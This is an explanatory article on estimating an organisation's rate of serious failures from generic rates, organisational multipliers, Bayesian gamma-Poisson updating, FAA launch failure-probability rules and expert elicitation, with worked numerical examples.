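# Estimating an Organisation's Probability of Serious Failure with Expert Judgement and Bayesian Updating

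## What is estimated and how the calculation works

A company that runs refineries, launches rockets or operates reactors will get through most years without a serious failure, but regulators, insurers and its own managers may still need to estimate how likely one is. Engineering risk assessment has a family of methods for doing this. The analyst starts with a general failure rate for the activity, taken from industry records or expert judgement, and raises or lowers it according to signs of how well the organisation manages its risks. The analyst then updates the rate as the organisation goes through failures, near misses (events that could have become serious failures but did not) and quiet years, using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for changing a probability in the light of new evidence. The result is a failure rate with a margin of uncertainty, which the analyst can convert into a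 probability of failure over any relevant period.

Serious failures are too rare for an organisation's own count to give a reliable estimate of its rate. If one organisation has a true rate of 0.04 serious failures a year and another has 0.08, their chances of getting through ten years without a failure are 67 and 45 per cent respectively. Such a record therefore favours the lower rate by only about three to two. An industry average draws on far more data, but it gives the best-run and worst-run organisations the same rate. How much that matters depends on the event. Idaho National Laboratory's *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events* (2024) covers the occasions between 2009 and 2023 when American nuclear plants lost grid power. The overall frequency differed from plant to plant, both when reactors were running and when they were shut down. For most of the narrower categories of event,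 the data showed no such differences, so an average would be adequate.

"Serious failure" means an event of a type and minimum severity that the analyst defines in advance, for example a fire at a process plant that kills at least one person. The estimate covers how often such events occur, but not how severe they are. A full risk assessment also covers severity and causes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes risk modelling as two tasks that belong together, mapping the causal path from a hazard to a harm and estimating its likelihood and severity. It argues that estimates without scenarios cannot give a comprehensive picture. A single failure rate for an organisation contains no scenarios, so an insurer can use it to help decide which of two companies should pay the higher premium, but an engineer can't use it to decide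 which valve to replace.

### Rates, probabilities and degrees of belief

A rate is an expected number of failures per unit of exposure, and exposure is the amount of activity over which the analyst counts failures: years, launches, runs of an AI agent. A probability is the chance of at least one failure within a stated amount of exposure. If failures occur independently of one another and the rate stays constant, the rate gives the probability:

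p = 1 − exp(−rate × exposure)

At a rate of 0.04 failures a year, p is 3.9 per cent over one year, so close to the rate that people often swap the two without harm. Over ten years, p is 33 per cent, while multiplying the rate by the number of years gives 40 per cent. Over fifty years, p is 86 per cent, while multiplying gives an impossible 200 per cent.

An observed frequency differs from a degree of belief. One failure in three years is an observed frequency of 0.33 a year. Nobody observes the organisation's underlying failure rate, so a number for it expresses what an analyst believes on the information available, and a colleague with other information may reasonably give a different number. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (Bedford, Quigley and Walls, 2006) uses the usual terms for the two kinds of uncertainty involved. Aleatory uncertainty concerns which year a failure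 will come, and it would remain even if the analyst knew the rate exactly. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the rate itself, which the analyst includes in the model so that evidence can reduce it. The boundary between the two depends on the model, because the classification that Bedford and colleagues adopt treats uncertainties as epistemic when the analyst wants to adjust them through learning.

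They also treat as a separate case a person's uncertainty about their own future actions, which subjective probability cannot measure but an independent observer can assess. This seems a reason for someone outside the organisation to make the estimate, because the failure rate depends so much on what its managers will decide.

### From the generic rate to the posterior

The starting estimate has two levels, one for the activity and one for the organisation:

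rate for this organisation = generic rate × multiplier

The generic rate is the expected number of serious failures per unit of exposure for a typical organisation doing the activity. The analyst takes it from a reference class, a set of comparable organisations or activities. The analyst derives the multiplier from organisational indicators, which are observable signs of how well an organisation manages risk, such as audit results or staff turnover. A multiplier of 1 means that the organisation is typical, and a higher one means that the analyst expects it to fail more often.

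Oil and chemical companies routinely use a formula like this. API 581 is the American Petroleum Institute's procedure for deciding when to inspect equipment. According to *RBI 581 Overview*, a guide by the software vendor Cenosco, it calculates the probability of failure by multiplying three terms: a generic failure frequency from industry tables, a damage factor that changes with time, and a management systems factor for the quality of the company's programme for keeping its equipment sound. The formula applies to pieces of equipment, not whole companies, but the management factor serves the same purpose as the multiplier.

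To apply Bayes' theorem, the analyst needs to state both an estimate of the failure rate and how certain they are of it. If two analysts both estimate a rate of 0.06 a year, one after studying hundreds of comparable organisations and the other with little more than a guess, the same new evidence should change the second analyst's estimate more. The analyst therefore expresses the estimate as a probability distribution over all possible rates. This distribution is called the prior before the analyst considers the organisation's own record, and the posterior afterwards.

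The prior for a rate is usually a gamma distribution, which covers all positive values and has a long right tail. It has two parameters, a shape *a* and an exposure *b*, and its mean is *a*/*b*. The prior carries about as much weight as having already observed *a* failures in *b* years, so *b* is the prior strength, measured in years of observation. The density at a rate λ is proportional to λ^(a−1) × exp(−bλ).

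The likelihood links this belief to the record. It is the probability of seeing exactly what happened if the rate had a given value. For x failures in an exposure T, again with independent failures and a constant rate, the Poisson formula gives a likelihood proportional to λ^x × exp(−λT). Bayes' theorem instructs the analyst to multiply prior by likelihood and rescale the product so that the total belief is 1. The exponents simply add:

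posterior density ∝ λ^(a+x−1) × exp(−(b+T)λ)

The updated distribution is also a gamma distribution, with shape a + x and exposure b + T. The update adds the observed failures, x, to a and the observed exposure, T, to b, so the new mean is (a + x)/(b + T).

### A small example

Suppose typical organisations in an industry have 0.04 serious failures a year, and an analyst assigns one organisation a multiplier of 1.5 based on its indicators. Its starting rate is 0.04 × 1.5 = 0.06 failures a year. The analyst gives this estimate the same weight as 25 years of observation and represents it as a gamma distribution with shape 1.5 and exposure 25 years, which has a mean of 1.5/25 = 0.06. After three more years, the mean rises to 2.5/28 = 0.089 if the organisation has had one failure in that time, or falls to 1.5/28 = 0.054 if it has had none.

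| State of knowledge | Shape, exposure | Mean rate per year | Central 90% of belief | Chance of a failure in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the record | 1.5, 25 | 0.060 | 0.007 to 0.156 | 5.7% |
| No failure in 3 years | 1.5, 28 | 0.054 | 0.006 to 0.140 | 5.1% |
| One failure in 3 years | 2.5, 28 | 0.089 | 0.020 to 0.198 | 8.4% |

One failure raises the estimate by almost half, while three years without a failure lower it by a tenth. This difference is reasonable because an organisation with a rate of 0.06 would go three years without a failure about 84 per cent of the time, which is roughly what the analyst already expected. The ranges are wide in every row, and those after a failure and after none overlap for most of their length.

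The last column is slightly lower than the earlier formula gives for the mean rate, because the analyst has to average the probability over every rate that might be true. For a gamma distribution, the average probability over a future exposure t is 1 − (b/(b + t))^a. The correction hardly matters over one year, but over ten years, after one failure, the averaged figure is 53 per cent, compared with 59 per cent if the analyst treats 0.089 as the known rate. The averaged figure is the one to report because, as Bedford and colleagues argue, uncertainty about an abstract parameter can be interpreted only through the uncertainty it produces in observable outcomes.

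The estimate would have moved further on the same record if the prior had been weaker. The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the observed frequency, weighted by their exposures, here 25 years and 3 years. A belief that rests on the equivalent of 25 years of observation should therefore change less after one bad year than a belief that rests on five. The strength of the prior can matter as much as the record. With the same prior mean of 0.06 but an exposure of only 5 years, one failure in three years would raise the estimate to 0.16, and a clean record would lower it to 0.038. With an exposure of 100 years, the two results would be 0.068 and 0.058.

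Kelly and Smith (2009) give a real calculation of much the same kind in *Bayesian Inference in Risk Assessment*, course material for the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They update the frequency with which a plant loses offsite power. Their prior for the industry is a gamma distribution with shape 1.58 and exposure 43.96 years, which gives a mean of 0.036 losses a year. The plant has had one loss in 9.2 years. Taken alone, its record gives a rate of 0.109 a year, three times the industry's figure. The posterior mean is 0.049, and the central 90 per cent credible interval moves from 0.005–0.092 to 0.011–0.11. The plant's estimated rate is now somewhat above the industry average, but most of the excess in its own record is gone, because a single event in nine years could easily be bad luck. For failures counted per attempt instead of over time, Kelly and Smith use a beta distribution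 in place of the gamma. One failure to start in 75 attempts raises their estimate of a standby diesel generator's failure probability from 0.0050 to 0.0074 per attempt.

### Where the method came from

The calculation grew out of probabilistic risk assessment, the practice in nuclear engineering of breaking a possible accident down into combinations of component failures and human errors and working out the probability of each combination. These models first covered equipment failures and operators' errors, and management was added later. The SAM model, described in the National Academies' *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, has three levels: errors that form part of an accident sequence, errors such as poor maintenance that make technical failures more likely, and, above both, management errors that influence what people decide and do. *The work process analysis model (WPAM)*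 recalculates the probability of each minimal cut set, a smallest combination of failures that is enough to cause the accident, to account for the organisation running the plant. The process industry used a simpler method, as in API 581, which includes management as a single factor in a multiplication. Cross and Youngblood (2018), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for Offshore Applications*, a draft written by staff from NASA and Idaho National Laboratory, adapt the space and nuclear procedures to oil and gas platforms and include appendices on Bayesian updating and expert elicitation.

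Proposals for AI follow the same sequence. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests taking the prior from the domain's base rate, with different values for medical imaging support and algorithmic trading, and refining it as incidents accumulate in the particular deployment. The result is the probability that a failure leads to harm, given that the failure has happened in a system with a certain degree of automation. This is narrower than an organisation's failure rate, so an analyst would still have to estimate how often failures occur.

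### What to ask of any such estimate

A reader should be able to find out which organisations the analyst counted to get the generic rate, over what period, and what qualified as a failure. If experts supplied the rate instead, the reader should be able to find out how the analyst questioned them. Even the best records go out of date. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Reactor Operational Experience Results and Databases*, the industry-average figures in the regulator's standard plant models are updated every four or five years. The edition on that page uses data through 2020, and the laboratory planned the next one, with data through 2025, for around 2026. That delay may be tolerable for reactors, which change slowly.

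The multiplier needs justification because it can change the estimate substantially. In the example, it added 0.02 a year to the starting rate, more than three times the reduction from three years without a failure. With the exposure held at 25 years, the estimate after one failure would have been 0.071 with a multiplier of 1 and 0.143 with a multiplier of 3. An analyst may have fitted the multiplier to accident data or chosen it by judgement, and the arithmetic is the same either way. *The work process analysis model (WPAM)* demonstrates its procedure on a single sample cut set, then varies the inputs to see how far organisational improvements would lower the risk. This shows that the calculation is feasible, but not that organisations with poor scores fail more often.

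The analyst can show how much the data moved the result by printing the prior beside the posterior, as Kelly and Smith do, together with the weight of the record, T/(b + T). In their example of lost offsite power, that weight is 17 per cent. It can be far higher when many plants pool their experience. One of their exercises starts from a mean of 0.001 small coolant leaks per reactor-year, with a prior strength of 100 reactor-years, and adds 2,276 reactor-years without a leak. The record then carries about 96 per cent of the weight, and the mean falls to about 0.00004. No single organisation could collect a record of that length. In the small example, the three years of data carry 11 per cent of the weight, so the estimate of 0.089 still depends mainly on the generic rate, the multiplier and the analyst's decision to give them the weight of 25 years of data.

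## Defining the failure and choosing comparable organisations

An analyst calculates a generic rate by counting the failures in a reference class and dividing by the exposure. This requires first deciding which events count as failures, how to measure exposure and which organisations to include. These decisions can affect the estimate more than several years of the organisation's own record. For example, two American agencies have published failure rates for new rockets from experienced developers, and one rate is almost three times the other.

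Rocket launch licensing is the clearest official precedent for these choices. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches, and applicants must estimate how likely their rocket is to fail, even if it has never flown, so that the agency can judge the danger to the public. The FAA (2026) now issues all launch licences under a single set of rules, Part 450, in which 14 CFR 450.131 covers failure probability. For a rocket with fewer than two flights, the estimate must account for all previous flights of vehicles developed and launched "in similar circumstances". The estimate applies to a rocket design rather than a whole company, but the company's experience helps to determine which circumstances are similar.

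### What counts as a failure

Under 14 CFR 450.131, a rocket fails if it does not complete any phase of normal flight. It also fails if something abnormal happens that could bring a stage or debris down outside the planned path, either on this mission or on a future one of similar capability. The FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, a draft advisory circular from August 2025, explains the rule clause by clause. The definition concerns public safety, so it differs from the usual meaning of a failed mission. If a satellite reaches the right orbit but never switches on, the mission has failed but the rocket has not. A rocket that underperforms badly and reaches orbit only because its payload is light does count as a failure, since with a heavier payload it might have come down somewhere dangerous.

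Suppose a rocket has flown ten times. It exploded once, strayed from its path once but still delivered its satellite, and once flew perfectly but carried a satellite that then stopped working. An analyst who counts only explosions finds one failure in ten flights. The FAA's definition gives two failures, because it also includes the flight that strayed. A count of failed missions also gives two, but it includes the flight whose satellite stopped working instead of the one that strayed. A satellite insurer could be right to use the mission count, and a regulator protecting people on the ground could be right to use the FAA's, but neither should use the other's count.

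Under the FAA's wording, some near misses count as failures. This gives the analyst more events to count, but the analyst must then avoid using them again as separate near-miss evidence. The wording also requires a clear limit on deviation from the planned flight, because no flight goes exactly to plan. The FAA suggests a limit based on where the rocket would land if its engines stopped. The operator predicts an ellipse that should contain this point 97 per cent of the time, and may count a failure when the actual point lies outside an ellipse twice that size. Damage covered by the rules' exception for tests counts as neither a failure nor a success.

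Some events count as only part of a failure. For example, an operator may lose a booster after landing because of a fuel leak that could have destroyed it during either of two earlier engine burns. The operator may then score each burn as half a failure and half a success, so that the two half-failures add up to the one booster lost. This scoring shows that the danger was present during the burns, which a single failure recorded against the landing would not.

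### How to measure exposure

The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) counts failures per flight and defines the start of a flight as liftoff, meaning any motion of the rocket relative to its launch platform. The agency had considered using engine ignition, but operators sometimes shut engines down on the pad as planned, which is not a failure. A rocket that explodes before liftoff is not counted in the flight record, but the wider risk analysis must still include that danger if it could affect the public.

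In the 2025 draft, the FAA prefers operators to estimate failure separately for each stage or phase of flight, and a phase that never begins gets no score. Suppose the first stage explodes on two of ten flights and the upper stage fails on one of the others. The upper stage has then failed once in eight attempts, because it never fired on the two flights that exploded. The probability of losing the rocket is 1 − 0.8 × 0.875, or 30 per cent, which agrees with three failures in ten flights. Counting ten attempts for the upper stage would understate its failure rate.

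A unit of exposure works well only if each unit carries about the same risk. Launches vary in risk because a new rocket may still contain design errors and installation faults that later flights would expose. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, a NASA paper, Cross and Vesely (2018) estimate that the average rocket is up to ten times as likely to fail on its first flight as it is once mature. The FAA therefore treats the first two flights separately.

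### The first two flights

In October 2000, the FAA proposed assigning every rocket a failure probability of 0.31 for its first 15 flights and 0.10 for the next 15. Operators would have used a rocket's own record only after 30 flights. A rocket that had succeeded on all of its first 14 flights would still have been assigned 0.31 for its fifteenth, although a rocket with that failure probability would succeed 14 times in a row only about once in 180 tries. The FAA abandoned these fixed values as too rigid and set out a more flexible method in the 2005 guide it developed with the US Air Force.

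The guide's working group examined launches worldwide from 1980 to 2002 and found that the results of first and second launches depended greatly on the developer's experience. Developers who had never launched successfully had 8 failures in 11 launches (73 per cent), while experienced developers had 5 in 18 (28 per cent). If experience made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of experienced developers would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this figure suggests, because the test treats launches as independent and two launches by one firm may share a fault.

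For a rocket with fewer than two flights, the FAA does not use these percentages directly. Its baseline is the upper end of a 60 per cent two-sided binomial confidence interval. This is the failure probability p at which a record as good as the observed one, or better, would occur only 20 per cent of the time. For x failures in n launches, p solves:

Σ (k = 0 to x) C(n,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) = 0.20

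The solution is about 0.86 for 8 failures in 11 launches and 0.40 for 5 in 18. The method is deliberately cautious, and more so when there are fewer launches. If the inexperienced developers had failed 80 times in 110 launches instead of 8 times in 11, the baseline would have been about 0.77. An upper limit suits licensing, which aims to protect the public. It is less suitable for comparing companies, since one may get a higher figure only because its reference class is smaller.

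The FAA allows adjustments to the baseline for the operator's experience and other factors, and it may accept expert opinion case by case. It also accepts, in principle, Bayesian methods that combine the flight history of similar rockets with qualitative measures of the developer. As an example, it cites a 2004 article by Guikema and Paté-Cornell in the *Journal of Spacecraft and Rockets*.

### After two flights

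Once a rocket has flown twice, the 2005 method discards the reference class and uses only the rocket's own record. The FAA printed a table of reference values for this purpose, each of which is the midpoint of a 60 per cent confidence interval. The lower limit is zero if there have been no failures, and the upper limit is one if there have been only failures. After two successful flights, the upper limit solves (1 − p)² = 0.20, which gives 0.55, so the midpoint is 0.28.

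These midpoints are close to Bayesian means but not the same. The FAA also accepts a Bayesian estimate with a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability as equally plausible and has the same effect as adding one imaginary failure in two imaginary flights to the record. After x failures in n flights, the mean is (x + 1)/(n + 2), which gives 0.25 after two successes and no failures.

| Failures in flights | Lower limit | FAA reference value | Upper limit | Mean from a uniform prior |
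|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 2 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 2 in 2 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0 in 8 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 2 in 8 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

The choice between the two columns makes little practical difference, but the sudden change of method after the second flight matters much more. An inexperienced developer's rocket starts with a failure probability of 0.86, which drops to 0.28 after two successes. If both flights fail, the reference value still drops, to 0.72, so the rocket is rated safer than before it flew. An analyst who kept the reference class and added the two flights to it would get 8 failures in 13 launches (62 per cent) after two successes and 10 in 13 (77 per cent) after two failures.

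The FAA may also adjust the reference value. It can give more weight to a failure that reveals poor quality control than to one with another cause, and it can lower the estimate after an effective repair. Evidence that a rocket is reliable within certain conditions can also lower the estimate. The FAA gives the example of the space shuttle's booster seals, which leaked more often in cold weather before the *Challenger* accident. The quality of the operator's engineering can also justify a change, so the estimate can partly reflect the organisation itself.

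The final figure must stay within the confidence limits, so for two failures in eight flights it can range from 0.10 to 0.46, equivalent to a multiplier between about 0.4 and 1.6. The limits are less useful when a rocket has no failures, because the lower limit is then zero and doesn't restrict how far the estimate can be lowered.

The FAA and the Air Force had outsiders review a draft of the guide. The consultancy Futron and Ali Mosleh of the University of Maryland did one review, and Valen Johnson of the University of Michigan did the other. Both sets of reviewers judged the approach technically valid given the practical constraints. Futron and Mosleh noted that parts of it were less rigorous than classical statistics requires, but that there were too few relevant launches for anyone to meet that standard. Johnson developed an alternative, a hierarchical model that estimates the failure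 probabilities of many rockets together, so that each estimate also draws on the other rockets' records.

### Judging similarity

In its 2025 draft, the FAA now wants operators to keep the flights of similar vehicles in the estimate for a rocket that has flown two or more times. It suggests combining those flights with the rocket's own record by Bayesian updating. It no longer favours the old binomial table, because that method leaves out what the operator already knows about the vehicle and its developer. An operator may drop the similar vehicles only after the rocket has a long enough record to show that it differs from them.

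The new approach is still cautious, in that the predicted failure probability should not normally be lower than the rocket's own failure frequency. A rocket with one failure in two flights would usually have an estimate of at least 50 per cent, even if similar rockets failed only one time in ten. Bayesian updating alone would give a lower figure, as it did for the nuclear plant in Kelly and Smith's example.

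To find similar flights, the operator considers the vehicle, how its developer tried to make it reliable, and how the organisation works. The vehicle comparison is mostly about engineering, such as the propellants, the control system and how far earlier flights have proved the technology. For reliability, the operator looks at how thoroughly the developer tested the vehicle and analysed hazards. The FAA observes that developers who "fail fast" generally have more failures on early flights than those who try to fix weaknesses before launch, which is the traditional approach of American government programmes.

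The organisational criteria resemble the indicators an analyst would use to derive a multiplier. They include the independence and authority of the safety organisation, its audits and training, staff turnover, and safety culture. The FAA states that developers with immature safety programmes will generally have a higher likelihood of failure, but the draft contains no data on how much higher. The FAA also recognises that outsiders can see little of how another company works, and suggests using indirect evidence, such as the requirements that customers, regulators and launch sites have imposed.

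If an analyst includes only organisations with weak safety programmes in the reference class, the generic rate already reflects that weakness. Raising the rate in a later step with a multiplier for the same weakness would count it twice.

An operator can weight each past flight by its similarity to a flight of the rocket in question, from 0 for not at all similar to 1 for equivalent. One natural way to apply the weights is to multiply both failures and flights by them. Suppose there are 10 closely similar flights with 3 failures and 40 loosely similar flights with 4. If the closely similar flights get a weight of 1 and the loosely similar flights get 0.25, there are 3 + 1 = 4 failures in 10 + 10 = 20 flights, a rate of 20 per cent. Changing the weight of the loosely similar flights to 0.1 gives a rate of 24 per cent, and changing it to 0.5 gives 17 per cent. The analyst should report that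 range because the weight is a judgement.

The same question arises when an organisation changes its product. In the FAA's draft, past flights remain just as relevant after small changes, such as a refined guidance algorithm, and after most repairs that follow an accident. A new stage or a different type of propulsion can justify giving past flights less weight or excluding them. So can a new developer, even if the rocket design stays the same. Without such rules, a company could attribute every failure to an older version and claim a clean record.

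### Testing whether a grouping is meaningful

An analyst who tries enough ways of dividing past launches will eventually find one that gives the desired answer. The FAA therefore asks for a logical reason for each grouping and statistical evidence that it matters. It suggests modelling each group's failure probability with a beta distribution whose parameters are the number of failures plus 0.5 and the number of successes plus 0.5. The added halves come from the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when the analyst has little prior information. If two groups' distributions hardly overlap, the operator can treat the groups as different.

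The FAA's example covers the first two flights of new rockets from new operators, which had 19 failures in 67 launches. It divides these launches into three groups by whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the rocket had a brand-new engine.

| Group | Failures in launches | Observed rate | Mean of beta distribution | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 in 14 | 71% | 0.70 | 0.11 |
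| Medium | 4 in 27 | 15% | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Low | 5 in 26 | 19% | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| All | 19 in 67 | 28% | 0.29 | 0.05 |

The high group clearly differs from the other two. The low and medium groups overlap so much that the FAA does not consider them separate categories, and the low group failed slightly more often than the medium one. The two may still have different failure rates, because with only 26 or 27 launches in each, a real difference of ten percentage points would usually go undetected. The FAA asks operators to set a numerical threshold for significance, but in its example it judges the overlap from a graph.

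Another check applies after a rocket fails in flight. The operator counts the flights since the rocket's previous failure and should reconsider the method if that number is below 1/(1.5 × P), where P is the predicted failure probability. If P is 8 per cent, a second failure within eight flights of the first triggers a review. The check is very sensitive, because even if 8 per cent were exactly right, the next failure would come within eight flights about 49 per cent of the time. A single trigger is therefore weak evidence that the weights or the choice of similar vehicles is wrong, and the FAA intends it only as a prompt to look at them again.

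The FAA does not appear to have finalised the draft circular. The agency asked for comments by 24 September 2025 in its notice announcing the draft, *Advisory Circular No. 450.131-1, Probability of Failure* (2025). In April 2026 the circular was still not on the agency's list of issued guidance, *Commercial Space Advisory Circulars (ACs)*. Meanwhile, a committee of industry and government representatives asked the FAA to rework the rule on failure probability "to reflect practice", in its *Launch and Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee Recommendation Report* (2026). The five rule changes listed in ExecutiveGov's *Sean Duffy Unveils 5 FAA Rules to Streamline Space Licensing* concern other parts of the process. However, AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* reports that the FAA plans a broader overhaul of launch licensing in 2027.

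### Two counts of early launch failures

The FAA counted 5 failures in 18 launches by experienced developers, a rate of 28 per cent. Another official count, by Cross and Vesely, also covered experienced developers' first and second launches of new rockets, but found 15 failures in 151 launches, a rate of 10 per cent. If the true rate in the FAA's class had been 10 per cent, five or more failures in 18 launches would have occurred less than 3 per cent of the time. Bad luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, and the two counts use the same words with different meanings.

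| | FAA guide | Cross and Vesely |
|---|---|---|
| Launches | Worldwide, 1980–2002 | American rockets, 1980–2017 |
| Experienced developer | Has produced a rocket with an estimated failure probability of 33% or less | Has had at least five successful launches |
| New rocket | Generally a complete design with little or no flight experience | A new design or a significant modification of an existing one |
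| Failure | Incomplete flight or potential danger to the public | Loss of the mission, including loss of the rocket |

Much of the difference probably comes from what counts as "new". Cross and Vesely count nine versions of the Atlas 5 rocket as nine new vehicles, many of which differ in their number of boosters or the size of their nose cone. Most of these versions first flew with hardware that had already flown on another version. Under the FAA's guide, an analyst may treat rockets that share a core booster as a single vehicle, which would make many of the same launches later flights of a proven design.

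The FAA also requires less experience than Cross and Vesely. A developer can qualify with two successful launches and no failures, because that record gives a reference value of 0.28, which is below 33 per cent. Cross and Vesely require five successes. The failure definitions also differ. The FAA's includes dangerous anomalies on otherwise successful missions, while NASA's includes lost missions that endangered nobody. Neither source shows how much each difference changes the rate.

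Applying the FAA's upper-limit formula to NASA's count gives a baseline of about 0.13, compared with 0.40 from the FAA's own count. An established company launching a variant of a familiar rocket seems closer to the NASA class, while a company with two past successes and an entirely new design is closer to the FAA's.

Cross and Vesely also show how to estimate the failure probability of a rocket that has no close equivalent, by building a separate reference class for each type of part. In the early flights they studied, for example, first-stage liquid engines failed twice in 203 uses and fairing separations failed 3 times in 149. Combining such rates for a hypothetical two-stage rocket with three first-stage engines, two solid boosters and two upper-stage engines gives a failure probability of 0.134. If some parts have flown successfully on other rockets, they credit those parts with five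 earlier flights, and the estimate falls to about 0.09. This method uses far more data than a search for identical rockets would, but it can miss failures that arise only when the parts work together, and the amount of credit is again a judgement.

### A narrow class or a large one

A narrow reference class contains organisations that closely resemble the one in question, but usually too few of them to give a precise rate. Widening the class makes the rate more precise, but it may then be the wrong rate for this organisation. In the FAA's example of new operators, using all 67 launches for a rocket in the high group gives an estimate of 0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.05, while the group's own 14 launches give about 0.70. The larger sample makes the first estimate look reliable, but it is too low by about 0.41. The 14 launches are therefore the better guide in this case, despite their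 greater uncertainty.

The medium and low groups are better combined into one class. Together they have 9 failures in 53 launches, which gives a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Splitting them raises the standard deviation by a third to a half, and the two estimates differ by only 0.04. An analyst would need many more launches before splitting the groups could improve a forecast.

The choice is harder when the narrow class has almost no data. If only three comparable organisations exist and none has had a serious failure, the analyst cannot tell from their record whether the failure rate is low or moderate. The analyst can then start with a broader class and reduce its weight, so that a few failures in the organisation's own record will move the estimate further. Repeating the calculation with the broad class at full weight and with the narrow class alone is also useful, because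 it shows whether the choice of class could change a decision. It could if the two estimates were 5 per cent and 20 per cent and the decision depended on whether the probability exceeded 10 per cent.

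## Asking experts for the generic probability

If the reference class contains only a handful of organisations, or none similar enough to include, an analyst can ask experts for the generic rate, a procedure called expert elicitation. The analyst must express their answers as a gamma distribution with a shape and an exposure, the same form used for a count of past failures, in order to update it later with the organisation's own record.

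Most versions follow roughly the same order. The analyst selects experts, briefs them on the evidence and asks each for a few quantiles of the unknown rate, such as the median, which the rate is as likely to exceed as not, and the 95th percentile, which it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. The experts discuss their answers and revise them. The analyst then combines the revised answers and fits a distribution. Versions differ mainly in how much discussion they allow and whether the analyst tests the experts first.

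### Choosing and briefing the experts

Roger Cooke, the mathematician who devised one of the methods described below, writes in the magazine *Resources* that experts' citations and status do not correlate with how well they forecast. *Predicting the Validity of Expert Judgments* (Brito and Dawson, 2020), a study of underwater robots, repeats a more useful test for choosing experts from earlier research, which is whether they regularly make this kind of judgement at work and find out afterwards whether they were right. A claims analyst who follows hundreds of plants may pass that test for ordinary fires. Hardly anyone passes it for very rare events, because people see too few of them to learn from.

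Brito and Dawson also list faults that reviewers have found in past elicitations. Panels were too uniform, few experts had training in probability, and they had too little time to absorb the evidence.

The briefing should give every expert the same definition of a serious failure, the same unit of exposure and the same figures from the nearest reference classes. Otherwise the experts may disagree only because they have read the question differently, as happened with the two official counts of early launch failures. It should leave out the record of the organisation being assessed, because if the experts have already allowed for its two bad years, the analyst will count those years again when updating.

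### Wording a question about a rare event

Few people have a feel for the difference between an annual probability of 0.3 per cent and one of 3 per cent, so a count is easier to estimate. The analyst might ask an expert to imagine 100 typical organisations that each do the work for ten years, and to estimate how many serious failures they would have in total. The expert should choose a number that the true total is as likely to be above as below. The analyst then asks for a higher number that the expert thinks the total has only a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding.

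Suppose the expert answers 30 and 100. The question covers 1,000 organisation-years, so the median rate is 0.03 a year and the 95th percentile is 0.10.

Asking about ten years rather than one reduces the effect of luck on the expert's answer. If the question covered 100 organisations for a single year, an expert who knew that the rate was exactly 0.03 would expect three failures but should still name six as the surprising number, because counts that small vary a lot by luck. The analyst would misread that as doubt about whether the rate was 0.03 or 0.06. With ten years, and so 1,000 organisation-years, the same expert would expect 30 failures and name 39 as the surprising number.

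The analyst should not simply ask for a "best guess". *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) advises against it because the expert may give the most likely value, the median or the mean. For a skewed quantity like a failure rate, these three values can be far apart. In the distribution that fits the answers above, they correspond to 12, 30 and 38 failures.

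Another approach is to divide the rare event into steps, some of which have already happened. Brito and Dawson describe how eight experts assessed Autosub3, a robot submarine due to travel under an Antarctic glacier. The experts went through the faults in its history and estimated the probability that each would lead to a loss in open water, coastal water, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. This meant they did not have to estimate the chance of loss from scratch.

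### Fitting a gamma distribution to two answers

The ratio of the expert's 95th percentile to the median is 0.10/0.03 = 3.33. In a gamma distribution, this ratio depends only on the shape. It is 4.32 for a shape of 1 and 2.83 for a shape of 2, and trial and error with a spreadsheet's inverse gamma function gives a shape of 1.48 for a ratio of 3.33. With that shape and an exposure of 1, the median is 1.16. A median of 0.03 therefore requires an exposure of 1.16/0.03 = 38.7 years. The mean is then 1.48/38.7 = 0.038 failures a year.

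Two answers are just enough to fix two parameters, so the analyst should use a third to check the fit. This distribution has a 5th percentile of 0.0044, or about four failures in 1,000 organisation-years. If the expert thinks two or three failures would be quite likely, the gamma distribution does not describe their beliefs and the analyst should ask again.

The surprising number determines the prior strength, although the expert may not realise it. In the table, the median answer is always 30 failures in 1,000 organisation-years. The last column shows the estimate for an organisation with a multiplier of 1 after it has one failure in three years.

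| Surprising number | Shape | Exposure (years) | Mean rate | Mean after one failure in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5 | 156 | 0.032 | 0.038 |
| 71 | 3 | 89 | 0.034 | 0.043 |
| 100 | 1.48 | 38.7 | 0.038 | 0.059 |
| 130 | 1 | 23 | 0.043 | 0.077 |
| 253 | 0.5 | 7.6 | 0.066 | 0.142 |

An expert who says 59 instead of 100 gives the prior four times as much weight. Overconfidence therefore has a lasting effect on the estimate and makes it slow to respond when the organisation starts to fail.

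Applying a multiplier of 1.5 to the rate leaves the shape unchanged and divides the exposure by 1.5, to 25.8 years. The resulting prior is almost the same as the one in the example at the beginning, which has shape 1.5 and exposure 25.

### Four ways to run a panel

In a classic Delphi study, the experts answer separately without meeting, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and revise their own, usually over two or more rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague, but the experts may move their answers towards the middle of the group's range without learning why anyone disagreed.

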